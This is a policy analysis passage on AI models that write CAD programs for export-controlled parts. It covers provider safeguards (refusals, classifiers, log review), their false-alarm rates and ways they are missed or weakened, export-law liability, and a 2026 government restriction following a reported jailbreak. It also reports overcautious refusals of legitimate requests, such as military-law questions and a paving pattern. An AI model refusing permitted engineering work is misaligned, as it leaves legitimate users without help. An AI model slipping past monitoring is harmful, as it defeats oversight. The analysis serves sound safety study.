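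The results would be more useful if a third group had a budget for a drafter instead of an AI model, since a drafter is the closest existing substitute. A separate comparison among experienced engineers would also help, by measuring how much a skilled organisation gains from AI. The researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improve, each time with a new group that has no AI, so that the baseline doesn't change along with the models.

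## How a model provider can limit misuse, and where that fails

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of the steel plate with the 22 mm hole to a hosted AI model and asks for a CadQuery program. The provider has published rules of use and knows something about the account. It may have trained the model to refuse certain requests. It can also screen the message, inspect the finished program, review the account's history later, and reserve some functions for approved customers. Most of these measures are better suited to checking words and customers than shapes, which is a serious weakness when the request is a picture of a bracket.

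### Usage policies

A usage policy detects nothing by itself. It tells customers what they may not do and gives the provider grounds to close an account.

The general-purpose providers have different rules on weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its products to design, produce, modify or test weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban weapons development, procurement and use, "including conventional weapons". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention weapons, but it bans help with illegal activities, such as instructions for obtaining regulated goods. In separate guidelines, Google says it wants the Gemini app to avoid producing "guides for building weapons".

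Providers' policies cover export controls in less detail. Anthropic's specific ban on circumventing them applies only to weapons. Using Claude to send controlled pump drawings abroad without a licence would instead break Anthropic's general rule against illegal activity. OpenAI's and Google's policies have only general rules of that kind.

CAD companies' export clauses are more specific. Autodesk, the maker of AutoCAD, bars customers from uploading export-controlled information in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Its *General Terms* (2025) also bar anything subject to ITAR and make customers solely responsible for complying with export law. PrintPal, a small company whose AI tool writes OpenSCAD programs, goes further. Its *CAD Modeler Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit customers from designing weapon components, any item subject to ITAR, or any item that needs a Commerce Department licence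 for its destination. The *Terms & Conditions* (2026) of Zoo, which sells text-to-CAD software, prohibit any use that violates applicable law.

To follow the stricter clauses, users have to know how a part is classified, which often depends on the part's history. Some clauses forbid much more than the company can have intended. For example, Autodesk bars the use of its products for any part that "could result in death" or injury, which, read literally, includes car brakes and staircases.

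PrintPal has a more workable rule for safety-critical parts. Customers may design aerospace components or pressure vessels only if a qualified professional checks and certifies the result. OpenAI requires human review when customers automate high-stakes decisions about "product safety components". Anthropic requires human control when Claude's output drives dangerous machinery directly, but exempts code and tool paths that a qualified person reviews first. A workshop where a qualified person checks a copied part's program before cutting metal would therefore be exempt, even if no one had approved the part for use.

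### Account and identity checks

When someone opens an account, the provider typically sees their name, email address, payment method and approximate location. It can check the name against government lists of restricted companies and people, then accept or reject the customer. PrintPal instead has users declare that they are not on such a list or in an embargoed country, and acknowledges that it doesn't block access by country.

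Identity checks are most useful against organisations under sanctions, because the provider can refuse them without assessing the parts they want to model. But a sanctioned organisation may get around the checks by buying through a company that isn't on the sanctions list, and the checks may wrongly block an honest customer who shares a name with someone on it. Identity checks also wouldn't stop an amateur with a clean record from copying an aircraft bracket.

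The model provider may not know who the user is. PrintPal sends its users' prompts and pictures to outside model providers, whose direct customer is PrintPal. OpenAI requires its approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but exempts applications that only use a model to power their own features. A CAD program with an AI assistant would probably be exempt, so the CAD company would be responsible for checking its users.

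### Trained refusals

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests as they generate an answer, based on the conversation and any pictures in it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes these refusals from system-level ones, where the provider's software blocks the request and returns an error or nothing at all. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) explains in an audit of chatbots that everything built on a model inherits the safety trained into it. A CAD company that builds on someone else's model therefore inherits that training, but it may not get a filter that the provider added to its own chatbot.

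A model can refuse a legitimate request because of the words in it. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about military law and doctrine that had valid answers. Some smaller models refused to answer, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused. Newer models may do better, but a model could make the same kind of mistake when an engineer mentions that a pump belongs to a military aircraft.

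It can be hard for a user of design software to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. In a forum post, *AI refuses Designs based on Politics?*, an architect describes asking an AI assistant for a brick paving pattern that already existed on site. The assistant failed repeatedly and eventually said that it could not make "hooked crosses". The architect suspected that a filter for hate symbols had blocked an ordinary pattern, but this is one person's guess about one tool.

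With CAD, missing a harmful request is probably a more common mistake than refusing a harmless one. "Make this bracket 5 mm longer" contains no alarming words, whatever the bracket is for. Honest engineers rarely explain why they want a longer bracket, so a model can't treat a missing explanation as suspicious.

No published test appears to measure how often models refuse to write CAD programs for regulated parts. The closest test is of models that turn pictures into meshes. In *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) submitted pictures of restricted objects and their look-alikes to six such models, two of them commercial services. The commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28%. Chatbots have also done badly in tests on planning violence. Most of those tested gave guidance on weapons, according to a report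 quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

A test for CAD would need honest requests as well as harmful ones. Researchers could gather repair and redesign requests from engineers, much as *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 messages that students sent to AI models while defending computer networks in a competition. All those messages had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake. Researchers might need permission to run the CAD test, because OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and Zoo bans using its service for benchmarking against competing or related products.

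### Classifiers on prompts, and the nuclear precedent

A classifier is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and labels it harmful or harmless. The provider can use the label to block an answer or send the conversation for review. Unlike a trained refusal, a classifier can be updated without retraining the main model.

The best-documented example in a field with export controls is Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which the company announced on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine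 or policy. They wrote the list so that sharing it would not reveal more highly classified information.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

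All the wrong labels were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. These were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. With 300 prompts, only about 81 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 44% chance of flagging none of those 81. The test is encouraging, but it cannot show that false alarms are rare enough for a service with millions of users.

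When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

A CAD provider would have a harder job, because someone who wants a copy of a controlled bracket can just ask for a bracket, while people asking about nuclear weapons generally have to use related terms. The NNSA could also draw on a fairly well-defined body of expertise, but export-controlled parts come from thousands of unrelated products, and no single agency could list the warning signs for all of them. A classifier might still work for a few categories that people name openly, such as gun parts, or for requests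 that mention a forbidden destination.

### One million requests

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider receives one million CAD requests, of which ten are malicious, and its classifier detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 10,000 legitimate requests and nine or ten malicious ones. These numbers are assumed because no provider has published real ones for CAD.

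true flags = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false flags = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,050 is therefore correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the flags from the million requests would take one person about 834 hours, or 21 working weeks. If the provider instead blocks every flagged request automatically, it turns away about 1,050 honest users for each malicious one.

Improving detection hardly changes this. Catching all ten malicious requests would add only half a true flag on average and leave the 10,000 false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags, so roughly one flag in 12 would be correct. One person could review them all in about a day.

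A second stage can have much the same effect. Suppose a slower system rereads every flagged conversation, clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 90% of the malicious ones. The provider is left with about 100 false flags and 8.6 true ones. Anthropic's grouped summaries play roughly this role for its nuclear classifier. But the second system needs information that the first one lacked, or the two will tend to make the same mistakes. In a nuclear conversation, that information may be that the user is discussing the news, but a bare request for a bracket may come with no further context.

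### Checks on generated code and geometry

A provider can also inspect what the model produces. A CadQuery program contains dimensions and perhaps some helpful variable names, but software usually has to run it to determine the shape. The provider already has the 3D solid if an agent builds and tests the part on the provider's computers, but would have to run the code itself if the model only returns code to the user.

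Software can then compare the solid with known designs. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* tested this on 28 designs for one type of banned gun part and many altered versions of them. The best method computes a kind of fingerprint from a shape's geometry. It missed two of about 4,000 altered parts, wrongly flagged none of 1,000 ordinary 3D models, and took about a tenth of a second per file. Columbia's researchers want a false-alarm rate below 0.01% before anyone deploys such a detector, and say that confirming a rate that low would take a much larger test. They also expect entirely new designs to escape such detectors.

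Liu and colleagues tried to recognise harmful shapes more generally, with less success. Off-the-shelf image filters caught at most 27.3% of the harmful pictures, largely because their developers had designed them to detect other content, such as pornography. A filter that the team trained caught 87% but also flagged 7.4% of harmless look-alikes. The check on finished shapes that was most accurate overall classified only 67.3% of look-alikes correctly.

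The team also retrained models to produce a plain cube in place of a harmful object. For one family of models, they found no setting that improved safety without spoiling harmless shapes. For another model, retraining worked well enough to combine with the filters. Together, they let through less than 1% of harmful shapes but blocked about 11% of harmless requests.

Both studies also used objects that suit a shape check. Liu and colleagues included only objects whose danger is visible from the outside, and Columbia's detectors looked for one type of part. An ordinary engineering part is much harder to judge. A coil spring 20 mm across could belong in a relief valve, a lawnmower or an aircraft door, and the program that generates it doesn't show which. Engineers normally model parts one at a time, so the provider may never see the assembly. Even the assembly wouldn't show who will receive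 the part or whether anyone will test it.

Even a perfect match with a controlled part wouldn't prove misuse, because a part's legal status depends on more than its shape, and the user might be a repair depot with the right to copy it. To check for matches, a provider would also need a catalogue of controlled shapes. If the catalogue contained detailed drawings, it would itself be controlled information, which few governments or manufacturers would want to give to every company that offers a CAD model. Fingerprints of the shapes might disclose less, but someone would still have to collect the shapes and keep them up to date.

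### Review of logs

Logs let a provider look at many requests together. One request for a bracket is uninformative, but 40 requests for parts of the same fighter aircraft, from a customer who also asks about shipping to an embargoed country, would be worth investigating. The provider can then warn the customer, suspend the account or in some cases inform the authorities.

Google combines automated systems with human review to find misuse, according to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The file-sharing site Thingiverse takes a similar approach to gun designs. It told Tom's Hardware that AI would only flag them and a person would decide whether to remove them.

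Counting flags per account can reduce false alarms, but by less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a 1% false-alarm rate and 20 requests per account, only about one honest account in 1,000 would collect three or more flags. But the errors depend on the kind of work, so an engineer who designs aircraft parts all day will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, while someone who designs furniture may never do so.

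By the time a log reviewer sees a pattern, the user also already has the files, and closing the account doesn't recall them. Log review therefore works better against a long copying programme than against someone who wants a single part. It may also expose confidential drawings to strangers when humans do the reviewing. Some customers negotiate contracts under which the provider keeps no logs, so it has nothing to review.

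### Restricted access, and the precedent from biology

A provider can reserve sensitive functions for people it has approved, rather than judge every request. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in certain fields, through programs such as its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Neither program covers engineering design. OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions to its policies after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

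Biologists have debated a stricter version, called managed access, for AI tools that design proteins and other molecules. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides who may use it and how. It can then monitor inputs and outputs, limit use and prevent further training. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, considers managed access a poor fit for current tools because security experts haven't defined the threats clearly enough to determine which tools need it or who should qualify. Rivera adds that it would hinder researchers who want to build on a tool, and that the academic groups that make most of these tools couldn't afford to run it.

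Rivera doesn't rule it out for future tools and recommends that US national laboratories be able to host high-risk models with different levels of access. Some developers have made voluntary commitments instead. By April 2025, an initiative on the responsible use of AI in protein design had 186 signatories.

Much of Rivera's argument also applies to CAD. Academic groups developed many of the specialised models, and nobody has defined which abilities would justify restricting them. But someone with a CAD file can make the part at any of a vast number of workshops, or on a machine at home, whereas most people who want to make a designed molecule order custom DNA from a limited number of companies, which can screen the order.

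It is also unclear which CAD function a provider would restrict, because the same ability reproduces both a controlled bracket and a broken washing-machine bracket. Restricting all picture-to-CAD conversion would affect everyone who uses it in order to stop perhaps a handful of requests in a million.

Approval could be more useful for sparing legitimate specialists from false alarms. A provider could treat enrolment in the joint US–Canadian certification programme for defence suppliers as evidence that a company has a good reason to ask about military parts, and loosen the filters on its account. The provider would still need computers and staff cleared to handle the drawings. Approved customers could also misuse their access, but they would have more to lose than an anonymous user.

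### The cost to legitimate engineers

False alarms matter more in CAD than in casual conversation because design takes many steps. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of requests at random, an engineer who makes 20 requests in a session has an 18% chance of at least one interruption. If it wrongly blocks 11%, as Liu and colleagues' combined defence did, the chance rises to 90%, and few engineers would keep using the tool.

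The burden would also fall more heavily on people who repair aircraft, maintain power stations or supply armed forces. Some of them already face other restrictions. For example, a defence supplier with ITAR drawings is not allowed to upload them to Autodesk.

A correct refusal often has little benefit, since the user may find the design elsewhere. Liu and colleagues searched three file-sharing sites for 83 of their test objects and found something broadly similar for about 86% and a close match for 42%. Blocking makes most sense when the user has stated a forbidden purpose or the request matches a known design with almost no lawful use. For an ordinary bracket, the evidence is normally too weak to justify blocking.

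Providers also have gentler options, such as having the model ask what the part is for, or include a note with the program saying that anyone fitting a copy to an aircraft needs approval first. A smuggler would ignore the note, but many people who might install an unsafe copy mean no harm and may not know the rules. A warning could prevent some accidents with almost no inconvenience to other users.

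### Models that run without a provider

Every safeguard so far, apart from trained refusals, depends on a company that controls the user's access to the model. With an open-weight model there is no such company, and Rivera writes that there are "no effective means of monitoring or controlling its use".

A model keeps its trained refusals when someone downloads it, but retraining can weaken them, and some open models rarely refuse to begin with. None of the open-source models tested for UniSAFE refused unsafe requests. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the best open-source model preserved the harmful features of objects about as well as the leading commercial service.

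Specialised CAD models, which research groups often train on public data, may give a provider even less information about a user's purpose. CAD-Recode takes a point cloud and returns a script, so there is no conversation in which the user could reveal a purpose or be asked about one. Developers of these models also differ on whether misuse is a risk. *Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs* (2024) acknowledges that a malicious user could design weapons with its method, and asks readers to watch for misuse and report it. *StepCAD* (2026), which turns meshes into CAD code, answers a standard checklist question about safeguards with "The paper poses no such risks."

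Strict filters on hosted models could make this problem worse. An engineering firm that keeps getting refusals, or doesn't want strangers to read its drawings, has a good reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers. The provider would then have no logs of the firm's work and no way to notice if an employee misused the model.

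## Who is legally responsible when a model outputs controlled technical data

A provider whose filters miss a request for a controlled bracket may itself have broken US export law. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, former State Department lawyers now at the Law Reform Institute, argue this in a Just Security article on model outputs published on 12 December 2025. No court or agency appears to have endorsed their reasoning, and it fits some uses of a CAD-generating model much better than others.

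### Why the provider may be the exporter

Khawam and Schnabel start from the legal definitions of controlled information, which depend on its content and not on who or what wrote it. So if a drawing of a controlled part would need an export licence, a CadQuery program with the same dimensions would need one too, even if no human had ever read it.

Someone must also be responsible for the export. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". ITAR doesn't define the word, but its use there implies the same kind of control. When an engineer emails a drawing to a factory abroad, the exporter is the engineer or the engineer's employer.

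When someone abroad prompts an American model, Khawam and Schnabel consider the exporter to be the company that developed the model and gave the user access. They rule out the user, who is the recipient. The company decides who can use the model, which safeguards to apply and whether to offer the model at all, and they consider this control sufficient, though imperfect. They call this the "most defensible analysis" and apply it only to closed models that one company both develops and deploys.

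Responsibility is harder to assign when a CAD company builds an assistant on someone else's model. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) says "the AI developer or deployer" could be responsible, without choosing between them. The CAD company knows more than the model's developer about its customers, but less about what the model can do. Autodesk's and PrintPal's terms make customers responsible for complying with export law, but those terms don't bind the government.

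### What models produced in the Law Reform Institute's test

The argument matters in practice only if models can produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute tested this with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The team asked plain questions and used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), so a determined user would probably have obtained more.

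One category is a low threshold, since a model could meet it while giving nothing useful in any of the others. The article also gives no figures for how often models answered or refused. Khawam and Schnabel, who present the results as a proof of concept, withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules. That is reasonable, but it means nobody else can repeat the test or tell whether any of the answers described a part's shape.

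Nobody made any of the items either, so it is unknown whether the information was correct. Errors could affect the provider's liability. If a model is asked for a controlled bracket and gets the spacing of the bolt holes wrong, its answer may look like a manufacturing drawing, but a bracket made from it wouldn't fit. The provider could then argue that the information was not required to make the controlled part. Given how often models got dimensions wrong in 2026 benchmarks, that defence might cover many generated CAD programs, though it will cover fewer as models improve.

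### Published information, intent and remote access

Both sets of US rules exempt published information, but Khawam and Schnabel argue that this exemption may not cover a model's output, even if the model learned mostly from public material. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, they say, and some public material doesn't meet ITAR's narrower test. They add that an answer sent to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

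The reply is convincing for some CAD programs. If a model reproduces a drawing that the manufacturer has posted freely online, the EAR exemption should normally apply. But a model might instead take a bracket's outline from a public photograph, add a standard hole pattern and calculate a suitable thickness. The finished design may not be public even though each ingredient is. It is less clear that a court would want to penalise a company for assembling facts that anyone could look up. Free-speech law could also limit the government. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection.

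Civil penalties for export violations don't require intent, so a provider could still face them even if a user had tricked the model. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. Strict liability is easier to justify for a company that ships crates and can inspect each one before it leaves than for an AI provider that sends out millions of answers no employee reads. Even with good filters, the provider could commit violations it never hears about, and the government might not hear about them either. Khawam and Schnabel note that a user who prompts a public model leaves little evidence that investigators could find independently, which makes the provider's own logs unusually important.

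The objection with the most official support is that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat the use of cloud software from abroad as an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. An American company therefore exports nothing when an engineer abroad uses its web-based CAD software to draw a bracket. An AI company could argue that the same reasoning applies to its service.

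With ordinary CAD software, the engineer supplies every dimension, whereas a model may supply dimensions the engineer didn't have, so some lawyers distinguish between access to a model and the answers it gives. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) doubts that using a model remotely is itself an export, but considers it arguable that particular outputs are controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that an answer clearly reaches the user, but that under BIS's past guidance, merely being able to obtain controlled information does not count as a release of it. The exporter argument is therefore better suited to penalising a company for a particular answer than to banning a model in advance.

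### Applying the argument to a CAD program

Suppose the plate with the 22 mm hole is an export-controlled part of a military aircraft, and its drawings are unpublished. A hosted model returns an accurate CadQuery program for it. If the user is a US citizen in Ohio, there is no export. If the user is a Canadian in Canada, there is an export, but it may not need a licence. If the user is a South African working in Ohio, the provider may need a licence, because US rules treat giving controlled information to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If the user is a Russian in Russia, the law may forbid the transfer altogether.

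All four users could send the same picture and receive the same program. If a commercial pump uses an equivalent plate, that program may not be controlled.

Responsibility also depends heavily on where the dimensions came from. If a user abroad names an aircraft and asks for one of its brackets, and the model produces accurate dimensions from its training data, the provider has sent the user information they lacked, which is close to emailing them a drawing. In reverse engineering, though, the user usually already has the bracket and uploads a scan of it. The provider adds a sequence of operations and perhaps some guesses about tolerances, but the shape comes from the user.

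The definitions don't clearly exclude information the recipient already had, so a strict reading could still make the provider an exporter. A more lenient reading would treat the model as a tool the user ran on their own data, much like scan-to-CAD software. Khawam and Schnabel don't discuss this case, although it is the one BenchCAD's ethics statement describes. The argument that the provider is an exporter may therefore be weakest for the activity that CAD-generating models do best.

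### Why providers can't easily comply

Khawam and Schnabel describe a "trilemma" for AI companies. The companies can't reliably classify each answer before sending it, can't block whole technical fields without ruining their products, and can't ignore the law without risking penalties.

Classification may become easier. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave Claude Opus 4.8 descriptions of several products and a tool for searching the regulations. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising results. The model combined rules from different parts of the EAR, converted units correctly and recognised an AI accelerator board from a picture alone. But the test was small and informal, and the model sometimes relied on hints in the questions. IAPS considers any error rate above zero unacceptable, and points out that checking a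 classification takes a person as much effort as making one.

Better classification would help most with products that have a recognisable name or a measurable performance threshold, and much less with a plate whose status depends on old development records. The provider would still need to know who was asking. Users can lie about their nationality and hide their location, and even a user's true location doesn't reveal their citizenship.

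Blocking whole fields would avoid these judgements but stop far too many requests. US export controls cover parts of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and electronics, so a cautious provider might have to refuse most requests for pump housings and aircraft brackets. Foreign competitors without similar restrictions would gain customers, and their models might still provide the controlled information. The EAR allow BIS to relax a control when a comparable item is available abroad, but BIS assesses items one at a time, and a model can produce information about thousands of them.

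In practice, providers offer their models with general safeguards and accept the legal risk. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to decide which risks matter most, demand strict compliance for the most sensitive technologies and be more flexible about ordinary dual-use items. For CAD, providers might then have to block requests for a short list of named items but not classify every part. This rule would miss parts not on the list, but companies could follow it.

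Testing what a model can produce can itself create legal problems. If a tester gets a model to design a controlled part and shows the result to a Canadian colleague in the same office, that may be a deemed export. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem in tests for biological weapons, where a licence can take a month or more and companies want to finish testing within weeks. They suggest clear guidance and narrow exemptions for approved testers. They also see a benefit in potential liability for a model's answers, because it gives companies more reason to test. Meanwhile, companies can use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, restricted access and detailed logs, and are already common in universities and the defence industry.

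Neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when Khawam and Schnabel published their article, and neither appears to have done so since.

### Open-weight models and rules outside the United States

Khawam and Schnabel leave open-weight models out of their analysis. When someone abroad runs a downloaded CAD-generating model, its developer doesn't send the resulting program, which didn't exist when the developer released the model. If an American company hosts the same model for foreign customers, that company looks much more like the exporter.

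The government could instead control model weights, but it has barely tried. A January 2025 rule placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, which would not have covered published weights or a small CAD model in any case.

Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, a person or company is an exporter if it decides to transmit controlled technology electronically outside the EU, or to make it available electronically to people there. A company that hosts a model for users outside the EU could fit that description, though it could argue that it never decided to transmit a particular drawing. Neither the EU nor the UK has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a European provider would mainly need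 to know where its users are, which is easier to estimate than their nationality.

The UK also controls electronic transfers of technology, but the barristers' chambers 3PB says the UK's rules were written for "physical goods and human inventors". SIPRI reports that many governments are unsure how international export-control standards apply to AI algorithms, training data and models.

### The June 2026 restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

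The US government has used export law against deployed models once, in a dispute about hacking, not engineering parts. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

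The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the version for general use. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it gave users the abilities of a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

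Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate rule lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need.

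Both grounds were open to challenge. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The order also treated access to a model as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the government's side, which is that export controls have long covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is a typical dual-use capability.

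The order also didn't adopt Khawam and Schnabel's argument about outputs. It restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make. The Cato Institute quoted the two lawyers' description of export rules as "ill-suited" to AI as a reason to doubt that the rules cover AI models. Khawam and Schnabel believe the rules do cover outputs, and they used the phrase to explain why applying the rules to outputs is hard.

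No court decided these questions before the restriction ended. Legion LegalTech, a software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what the company had changed. Anthropic did update its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which it would need to comply with a similar order without blocking all users.

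The government can therefore get a hosted model taken offline within hours, even on uncertain legal grounds and without identifying any output containing controlled technical data. It could try the same with a CAD-generating model it believed was helping a foreign military. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar example in which BIS uses its catch-all powers to restrict an AI model that might help someone develop a missile.

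## What benchmark and dataset authors can control

In June 2026 the US government got two hosted AI models taken offline within hours. It could not have done the same to a dataset that people had already downloaded, so researchers who build datasets have to make their most important choices before release: which parts to include, who may download them and under what licence.

BenchCAD is both a benchmark and training data. In the BenchCAD team's own experiment, a small open-weight model became much better at reproducing part families that its training data included. The team think model providers are better placed than benchmark authors to deal with the copying of regulated parts, which would be reasonable if people used BenchCAD only as a test.

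### The case for leaving benchmarks alone

A test set doesn't give anyone access to a model. Someone who downloads BenchCAD to copy a pump cover gets 17,900 programs for other parts. A few, such as one for a standard coil spring, might be useful by themselves, but suppliers already give away CAD files for many standard parts.

Benchmarks also help people who worry about misuse, because without them neither a provider nor a government could easily tell whether a new model copies parts better than the last one did. If BenchCAD had left out the harder parts, the AI companies that report its results would know less about what their models can do.

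The parts are also fairly generic. The team acknowledges that, because it generated them from recipes, the collection lacks much of what company designs contain, such as manufacturing tolerances and information about assemblies. The BenchCAD blog post, by contrast, describes the parts as the kind found on "a real bill of materials", meaning the list of parts in a product, and says they are not synthetic shapes. Both descriptions are partly right, because the types of part are real but the individual parts are invented. A BenchCAD gear may resemble gears in thousands of machines without being a copy of any of them.

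### Pipe flanges and the claim about safety

The claim that BenchCAD contains no safety-sensitive specifications is harder to accept as written. Its list of standards includes ASME B16.5, an American standard for pipe flanges, and B16.9, which covers elbows and other fittings welded to pipes. A flange is a ring at the end of a pipe, with holes for the bolts that hold it to the next pipe. It may have to contain steam or gas at high pressure, so the standard sets its thickness and bolt pattern for each pipe size and pressure class. The list also includes DIN 580, a German standard for the eye bolts that cranes use to lift machinery.

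Anyone can buy the standards, so none of this information is secret. The claim is true if "safety-sensitive" means information that should be kept confidential, but false if it means dimensions on which people's safety depends, because the flanges and eye bolts have such dimensions.

BenchCAD notes in its appendix on limitations that "standard-anchored" parts are not necessarily "standard-compliant". For a part family based on a standard, the software picks dimensions within the standard's ranges and preserves the relations between them, but it doesn't check the result against all the tolerances and material requirements. A BenchCAD flange might therefore fit the right bolts but fail at a pressure that a real B16.5 flange of the same size would withstand.

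This makes the flanges useless as a substitute for the standard, but it also means someone could mistake one for a compliant part. A clear warning would do more to prevent that than secrecy would. Someone who downloads a single flange program may never read the paper's appendix, so the team could put a comment at the top of each one saying that the part has no pressure rating.

### Training a small model on BenchCAD

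To test BenchCAD as training data, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, an open-weight model with two billion parameters that accepts images and text. A third of the training mixture came from BenchCAD and the rest from older collections that consist mostly of simple extrusions. One version trained on all 106 part families. The other trained the same way but without ten mechanical families, picked at random from those with enough examples. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, with the ten families still withheld from the second.

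The team then tested both versions on the ten families and on the remaining ones:

| Training | Ten families included? | IoU on the ten | Essential operations used on the ten | IoU on the other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | No | 0.397 | 0.305 | 0.577 |
| Fine-tuning only | Yes | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.640 |
| With reinforcement learning | No | 0.464 | 0.339 | 0.757 |
| With reinforcement learning | Yes | 0.761 | 0.989 | 0.753 |

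After reinforcement learning, the version trained without the ten families reached an IoU of 0.464 on them, compared with 0.761 for the version trained with them. The gap in essential operations was wider, at 0.339 against 0.989. The version trained without the families could often approximate an unfamiliar part but rarely built it the way an engineer would. It scored no worse on the other families, so leaving out the ten reduced performance only on those ten.

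The version trained on everything scored about 0.763 on BenchCAD's main task, writing a program from pictures. The team report two scores for the best general-purpose model, 0.318 and 0.397, and use the higher one on the BenchCAD project page. The comparison favours the small model because it was tested on new examples from part families it had been trained on. General-purpose models have also improved since May. Even so, a model small enough to run on a laptop beat far larger ones on a limited range of parts, and the team have published the data and most of the training settings needed to repeat the work.

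The case for leaving this problem to the deployment layer is weaker because someone can train a small model on BenchCAD and run it at home, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account. The people who chose the training data may be the last who could influence what that model can do.

The experiment provides much less evidence about export-controlled parts. The team chose the ten families at random, rather than for any connection with regulated equipment, and don't name them. The test parts came from the same recipes as the training parts, so the model only had to reproduce new sizes and variants of familiar designs, and it worked from clean computer renderings. A controlled part is usually one particular design, such as a bracket for a military aircraft, and BenchCAD already contains brackets. Repeating the experiment on real parts would be more informative, and *CADENA-Bench*,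 a reverse-engineering test with 3,396 real mechanical parts in six families, could be a starting point.

### Leaving families out

The results suggest that omitting a family with almost no civilian use would noticeably weaken small models trained on the dataset, but it is hard to think of such a family in BenchCAD. Leaving out all brackets would make the benchmark worse for ordinary engineering in order to hinder the copying of a few. The legal status of those few usually depends on their history and material, which a CadQuery program does not record.

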